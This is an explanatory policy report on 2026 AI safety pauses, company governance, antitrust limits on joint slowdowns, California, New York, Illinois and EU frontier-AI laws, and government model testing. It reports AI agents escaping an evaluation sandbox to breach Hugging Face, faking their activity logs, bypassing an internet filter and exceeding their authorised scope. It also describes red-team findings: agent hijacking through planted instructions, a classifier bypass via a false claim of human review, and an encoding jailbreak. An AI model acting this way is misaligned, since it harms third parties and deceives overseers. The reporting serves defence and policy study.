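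Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

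Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work over the following weeks.

| Work that stopped (2026) | For how long | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ExploitGym runs from 19 July, then research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Some code execution returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case | The accident |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Two weeks | The accident, though OpenAI also cited Astra's abilities |
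| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release, from 7 August | Until about the start of September | A written threshold |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The accident and the threshold |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments (announced 31 August) | Several weeks | Accidents involving its own models |
| OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models (by 25 September) | Until it is confident that it has additional safeguards | Further accidents |
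| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October (reported 28 September) | Shelved | Poor results in internal tests |

Public pressure can't explain OpenAI's first halt, which began two days before the company disclosed its role on 21 July, but it could have influenced the later ones. For example, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI after the disclosure, asking it to preserve evidence.

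OpenAI's staff gave different explanations for the August pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as telling reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat. A later OpenAI post says the two-week pause came after the incident and served to harden the training systems, which is closer to Glaese's account.

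OpenAI's decision to slow development of Astra had a clearer trigger. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until OpenAI had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

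It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required, since the rule at the Critical threshold was to halt. In August OpenAI slowed some work on Astra but continued other training and evaluations in environments that met its new security requirements. It could argue that the duty to halt didn't yet apply, because it had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, then confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly held, at the same time, that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate.

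OpenAI may have done the safety work while it was completing its tests. But the arrangement lets the company that loses from any delay decide when a model has crossed the threshold and when the safeguards are ready.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the evaluations and training environments that the company halted. Its February policy had not required it to halt them.

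OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run under the new requirements on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) named this as the trigger for the wider September pause. Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

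Unlike the other steps, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to have come immediately after an accident outside the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Of the decisions in these months, this looks most like routine safety practice working as intended, though it came days after the September pause.

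Some of this work has resumed. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and its later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it did not abandon the model line. They don't show when full training restarted or whether the September conditions had been met. Grande (2026) reported that on 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were still citing their voluntary pauses as they called for tighter guardrails on AI.

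### Do accidents move developers more than rules do?

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023, but Fortune described the August pause as the first time the company had paused any development in response to safety concerns. The simplest argument that accidents influence safety practice is that years of written rules, outside criticism and voluntary commitments had not produced a pause, but one serious breach was followed by several pauses.

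The missed warnings support the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Similar behaviour led to a narrow repair in early July and a broad halt two weeks later, by which time the agents had harmed another company. The two responses aren't fully comparable, since the people in charge of the repair knew less than those who ordered the halt, but a company that takes small warnings seriously would have passed the information on.

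Before July, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI required this monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, though it already had most of the technology to do so in June.

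Defenders of internal rules can answer that the accident doesn't explain OpenAI's handling of Astra. The model had no part in the attack, and the announcement came the morning after OpenAI reached its conclusion about the model's abilities. The threshold defined what the company should look for and gave staff who wanted to slow down a written reason to do so. OpenAI had also treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February, so it was already acting on its thresholds before the accident.

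Earlier safety work also sped up the response to the attack. OpenAI could extend its monitoring within weeks because it had already built and used an earlier version. It used similar tools to search old training runs for the origins of the agents' behaviour. A company without these tools would have known less about what had happened and would have had fewer options besides stopping everything or carrying on.

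On these arguments, the accident better explains the breadth of the change, and the threshold better explains the treatment of Astra. The accident may also have influenced the decision about Astra, since executives who had just apologised to another company might have been more willing to adopt a reading of the evidence as cautious as "cannot rule out". Messages from before July about what OpenAI planned to do if Astra came close to the threshold would help show whether the accident mattered. California's lawsuit could uncover such messages.

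Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its pauses as planned. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June and the executives' decisions after 19 July, which matter most for working out what caused the pauses.

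Even if accidents do have more influence, nobody who wants safer AI can responsibly use them as a tool, but people can prepare for them. A threshold that nobody has applied yet, or a monitoring system that covers only part of a company, may seem to have little influence until something goes wrong and executives need a solution within days.

### Who can overrule the executives?

A rule that a chief executive can change alone is easy to drop when it gets in the way. Companies can make this harder by giving other people a say in the decision. In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, but it may find this difficult to do over safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt brought him back within days.

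Smaller powers may be easier to use. A committee or trust can bind executives if they need its consent before acting, and it can judge their plans better with its own source of information. Its members should also have little to lose by refusing. In the race model's terms, a trustee who owns no shares has less reason than an executive to mind if a rival launches first.

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving people outside management a role in safety decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of management, elects some of the company's directors. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate, then inform the board and the trust. But if they want to go ahead mainly because other companies' models are already dangerous,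 both the board and the trust have to approve.

This exception applies where a company is most likely to fool itself. It can justify almost any release by arguing that its rivals would do the same anyway, and it saves money each time. Requiring two other bodies to accept the argument makes it harder to use, although their members may get most of their information about competitors from the company's executives.

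In other respects, version 3.0 gave the board and the trust less opportunity to object. Under the 2025 policy, executives who decided that the company's protections met the required standard had to share that decision with both bodies before going ahead. Executives now inform both promptly after approving a report. Since July 2026, the company has had to show the full text of these reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It can choose which employees see the full text, though they could still raise an alarm.

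In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. This partly corrects the problem that led to false pollution reports in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, but the trust that decides whether to accept them has no product to launch.

None of this stopped the company from withdrawing its pledge to pause. The policy in force at the time required the board's approval for any change, but only consultation with the trust. The directors and trustees may have agreed with the executives' reasons. A board can hold executives to a rule only while the directors want to keep it, and directors face much of the same pressure from competitors and investors as executives do.

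OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so it has less formal power over Astra than Anthropic's trust has in the exceptional case. The board committee that oversees these decisions could have objected to the release in September, but the framework didn't require executives to get the committee's approval first.

### Why companies hesitate to slow down together

In the two-company example, A and B would both gain if they agreed to take full precautions. The idea of such an agreement became more prominent in September 2026. That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). But a company that makes such an agreement with its rivals risks breaking competition law.

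In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release a new model for six months, a customer could argue that they had conspired to limit supply. The agreement would also protect their existing products from new competition, whatever their motives.

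Courts have been sceptical of the defence that competition is dangerous. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the law assumes competition is beneficial and leaves any exceptions to Congress.

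Encouragement from officials may not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to pause together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court found that oil companies were liable for price-fixing even though government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. The White House Accord is probably safer than a joint pause because it calls for companies to check their own models rather than limit what they sell. A version that set a shared limit on the pace of development would carry more legal risk.

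Antitrust law gives companies more freedom when each acts alone. It doesn't require a company to launch a product, and each pause in 2026 was a single developer's decision. Anthropic's promise to match the safeguards of careful competitors doesn't require an agreement either, since Anthropic only has to observe what they do. But if several chief executives publicly said they would slow down once the others did, an enforcer might treat their statements as an invitation to collude.

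A joint slowdown would also require companies to check on one another. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that restraint is fragile when capabilities are hidden, but competitors who share details of their products and plans give antitrust enforcers another reason to investigate. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by confirming that each company was keeping to the agreed limits without revealing its secrets to the others. The limits themselves could still be illegal.

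Antitrust law could also prevent mergers, which Armstrong and his co-authors thought were the most helpful way to reduce the number of racing teams. Regulators would probably challenge a merger between two leading AI developers because it would leave customers with less choice. Companies could instead reduce their enmity by sharing the rewards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study one such scheme, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

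It is hard to tell how much antitrust law has kept AI developers from agreeing to slow down, because a company that doesn't want to slow down can cite the law as a respectable excuse. A company that wanted to could describe its plan to the US Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge the arrangement.

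## What have laws on frontier AI changed so far?

A law can bind every leading developer at once, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a careless rival will overtake it. The laws passed so far make limited use of that advantage. California's law mainly requires developers to publish and follow rules they choose themselves. The European Union's requires more, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

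### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

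A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the use of its models inside the company. The statute doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these topics, but the developer must comply with the framework it publishes. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

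The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, either separately or as part of a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The company must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

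All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute counts four kinds of event as critical:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
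- A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly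 updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

These protections solve part of the problem with applying Dodd–Frank's approach to AI. A researcher who sees colleagues skip a test that the company's framework requires now has a legal violation to report. But SB 53 offers no reward, and it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such duties can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 doesn't protect that engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

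Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53's safety rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The act also gives the state no power to suspend a model, so it lacks the severe penalties at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and their co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions call this approach "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify* (2026). The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that this checking will happen. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify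 compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* is more favourable to the law but agrees that California needs stronger means of evaluation and better information on serious incidents.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against a misbehaving model that its own framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

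OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It had clarified in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and expert opinion, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

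The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

Under the statute, a false statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable. The statute has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI could therefore still be penalized even if it sincerely believed its own reading.

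Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state found the complaint weak or was still examining it. OpenAI defended its interpretation in public, but that counts only as a statement. The company would probably have answered its critics even without SB 53, but the law let those critics turn a dispute over wording into a possible legal violation.

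SB 53 might also encourage weaker promises, because a company can face a penalty for skipping a specific test it promised but has more room to argue if it promised only "appropriate" testing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute had found by July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines.

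This timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change. SB 53 was not among the three main reasons Anthropic gave, and competition would also explain the retreat. Internal legal advice would be better evidence, especially if it showed that a company had removed a promise because a court might enforce it. Even if SB 53 has not led companies to remove promises, it makes breaking them harder than rewriting them.

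### A breach that the law did not cover

The Hugging Face attack in July was the first major test of the reporting rules. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Three of the four kinds of critical incident clearly didn't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The fourth, deception by a model, came closer to applying, because METR found that some agents had faked some of their own activity logs. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception against the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion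 didn't apply, but would still need to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 wasn't the reason Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed what they did about the attack. Mission Local quotes the emergency office as saying that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is defensible because an office that received thousands of minor reports might miss an important one. But an AI system escaping a test environment and attacking another company is a warning that similar systems could do worse, and many such warnings will go unreported if the law only covers incidents that cause death or injury.

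Supporters of an earlier bill think it would have done better. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the earlier one would have covered the July attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both judgements are guesses, since the bill never took effect. A yearly audit might have revealed that OpenAI monitored its evaluations less closely than other work, but it could also have come at the wrong time or not covered evaluations.

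Bonta still opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, reported that he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, data security and other laws.

### New conduct or existing practice?

According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. They were publishing frameworks before 2026, but the duty to obey them was new. The table separates earlier practice from what the statute added.

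| Duty in SB 53 | Practice before 2026 | What the statute added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Twelve companies had done so by December 2025 | A duty to comply, with penalties |
| Report on each new model | Leading developers often published system cards | A fixed set of contents, including the role of outside evaluators |
| Report on risks from internal use | Companies decided what to tell the state | Regular confidential summaries |
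| Report critical incidents | Companies decided what to disclose | A 15-day deadline for a narrow set of events |
| Let risk staff report concerns anonymously | Companies set their own procedures | Monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors |

The laws probably led Anthropic and OpenAI to publish new frameworks. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the act took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed a similar bill, according to Mondaq. The framework aligned with the rules in California, New York and Illinois, but OpenAI presented it as a description of existing practice.

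The confidential summaries and the internal reporting channel are more likely to have changed conduct, because the law requires companies to do things regularly that many might not have chosen to do. But outsiders can't check, because the state's public records law exempts the summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports from disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

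Official figures are due from January 2027, when the emergency office must start reporting yearly on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers. Both reports will contain combined, anonymous information. With so few companies covered, a count of zero incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that serious events fell outside the definition.

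### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider (the company that places a model on the market) must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

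A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act and has to show compliance in some other way.

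The code covers more incidents than SB 53. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning that the model was involved, whether or not anyone is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that description much better than it fits California's, though it is less clear how the duty applies to unreleased models in a test outside Europe. KQED reported that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach.

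The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Investigations that could lead to such penalties usually take longer than the four months since August, so the early evidence is mainly about what companies have published.

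In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports that it found 39 of the required summaries of training data and believed another 20 were missing, so about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed. The lab gave most of the 38 it evaluated a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and concluded that most providers were treating the requirement as a formality.

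The count is preliminary, and another assessor might grade the summaries differently. The summaries also cover training data rather than protection against dangerous capabilities. Still, the act probably caused companies to publish many of them, because it requires a specific document that companies had little reason to produce otherwise. The low grades suggest that a law can lead companies to publish a document without making it informative.

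Public documents are a poorer guide for the safety chapter, because signatories give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission may therefore see changes in testing or security that outsiders cannot.

### Have European rules delayed AI models?

Developers give up more by delaying a release than by publishing information, so delays could be stronger evidence of a law's influence. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers compared EU and UK release dates with those in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

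Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% and 15%. The delays rarely affected access to the best model available. Users in the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. Those in the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use it through the API from the start.

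The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases (82%) mainly to regulation. Data protection law seemed to be the largest barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Products involving images, sound or live video appeared to face more difficulty than text products. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

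The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more release delays. The study suggests that this is because the EU enforces its rules more aggressively and clarifies them more slowly. If so, companies planning a release need to consider how they expect the regulator to act as well as what the law says, and those expectations can change without a new law.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays had become less common, perhaps because the companies had expanded their legal teams or regulators had made the older rules clearer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late in either market.

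The attribution relies on public explanations, and a company may prefer to blame regulation when its product isn't ready. The comparison could also understate the effect of European rules, because it would show no delay if they made a company postpone a release everywhere, including in the US. The report had no formal peer review, though GovAI says its technical reports receive extensive feedback.

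The study shows that law can influence when and where companies release models, but even an accurate count of delays wouldn't measure safety. A company might use the extra weeks to test a model or improve its safeguards, or it might only wait for legal review while selling the same model in the United States. To show an effect on safety practice, researchers would also need to know what the companies did during the delay.

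### Other states copy and extend the model

New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. All three use the 10²⁶ computing threshold and, according to Mondaq, can apply to developers based elsewhere whose models are available to people in the state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
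| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Some Illinois duties start sooner. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance begins in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

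Illinois's main addition is the audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They assess whether the company substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and state officials also receive the findings. The audits would give the state some of the systematic checking that SB 53 lacks.

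Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. Under the Illinois law, as in ordinary accounting, the company hires the auditor, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat could arise despite the rules on independence. Officials who receive the full report could reduce that problem by repeating some of the auditor's checks.

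California legislators have proposed other ways to organise outside assessment. As written in 2025, AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in court. That protection would give companies a reason to seek certification, but certifiers competing for their business could be tempted to set an easy standard.

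The same few companies are likely to be subject to all three states' laws, so the second and third laws add few developers. Their effect has to come from stricter duties or from lasting longer than California's law. The Carnegie researchers credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two, which makes it more influential than its first-year record suggests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

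### How developers shape the rules

Companies influenced these laws before they had to comply with them. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and its successor, SB 53, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes SB 53 as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update key definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Each time the definitions become outdated, deciding which developers the law covers therefore requires a new political fight.

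OpenAI later changed its position. It endorsed the Illinois law, including its audit provisions, and after the Hugging Face breach its leaders called for a stronger SB 53. Public pressure after the breach could explain the call for a stronger SB 53, but not the endorsement, which came before the breach. OpenAI may have preferred similar rules in several states to conflicting ones, and its own staff may have influenced its position.

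Some experts who advise on the rules also move to the companies. The Carnegie report lists one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as now working at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, as now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the group of people with relevant expertise is, which makes it harder for a state to find advisers with no ties to the industry. All three worked on the report before moving, and the moves don't show that it was biased.

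Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft of a federal bill that Anthropic wrote and has shared with members of Congress. The draft builds on an Anthropic policy proposal that covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either has yearly AI revenue above $500 million or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Covered developers would have to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the US Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. Unlike California, the federal government could stop a model, but only if all of the following were true:

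- Harm on the scale that California calls catastrophic (over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage) is foreseeable in the near term.
- The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are central subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would gain a single set of rules, and the public would gain a federal power to halt models, since no state has created such a power. But states would lose some of their ability to experiment. If Congress defined "incident" poorly, California could no longer correct the definition for companies within its borders.

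Anthropic may have either of two motives for supporting such a law. A company that already tests its models and publishes safety plans could use the law to impose costs on less prepared rivals while limiting stricter state rules. Or Anthropic may want a law because it would fall behind its rivals if it were careful alone, as the race model predicts and as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its pledge. Either motive would lead it to support national rules, so its response to amendments would be better evidence, particularly if legislators proposed lowering the threshold for halting a model or letting states add stricter duties.

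Members of Congress have competing proposals. One is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would adopt a version of the states' approach nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years, while leaving many other state AI laws in place. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states' laws already let developers meet some duties by complying with qualifying federal standards that are substantially equivalent.

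In late November 2026, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that several bipartisan proposals before Congress would require measures such as audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, but that none had become law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. If the new Congress passed a three-year override of state AI laws that covered outside audits, it could suspend Illinois's audit requirement before the first auditor started work in 2028.

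## What can governments change without a new law?

Governments already have powers over AI developers that they can use without a new law. They test models, enforce charity and consumer law, and buy AI, and their courts hear claims from people who say a product harmed them. Officials have mostly used these powers to make developers more careful, but in 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic to drop some of its limits.

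### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. Both bodies examine what models can do in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to break companies' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic give them access to their models under voluntary agreements.

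CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user, is the clearest case of a finding that led to a repair. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it went as follows:

1. In July 2025 CAISI's staff found two new security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker.
2. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads.
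3. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.
4. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so users were exposed for a time. UK AISI started earlier. From May 2025 it attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then attacked again after OpenAI strengthened them. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. They filed more than a dozen reports. Some led OpenAI to repair the product, and others to change how it enforced its policies or retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

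Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past one version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, a flaw Anthropic then patched. The testers also found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works for many harmful requests) that encoded conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response to address that whole class of attack.

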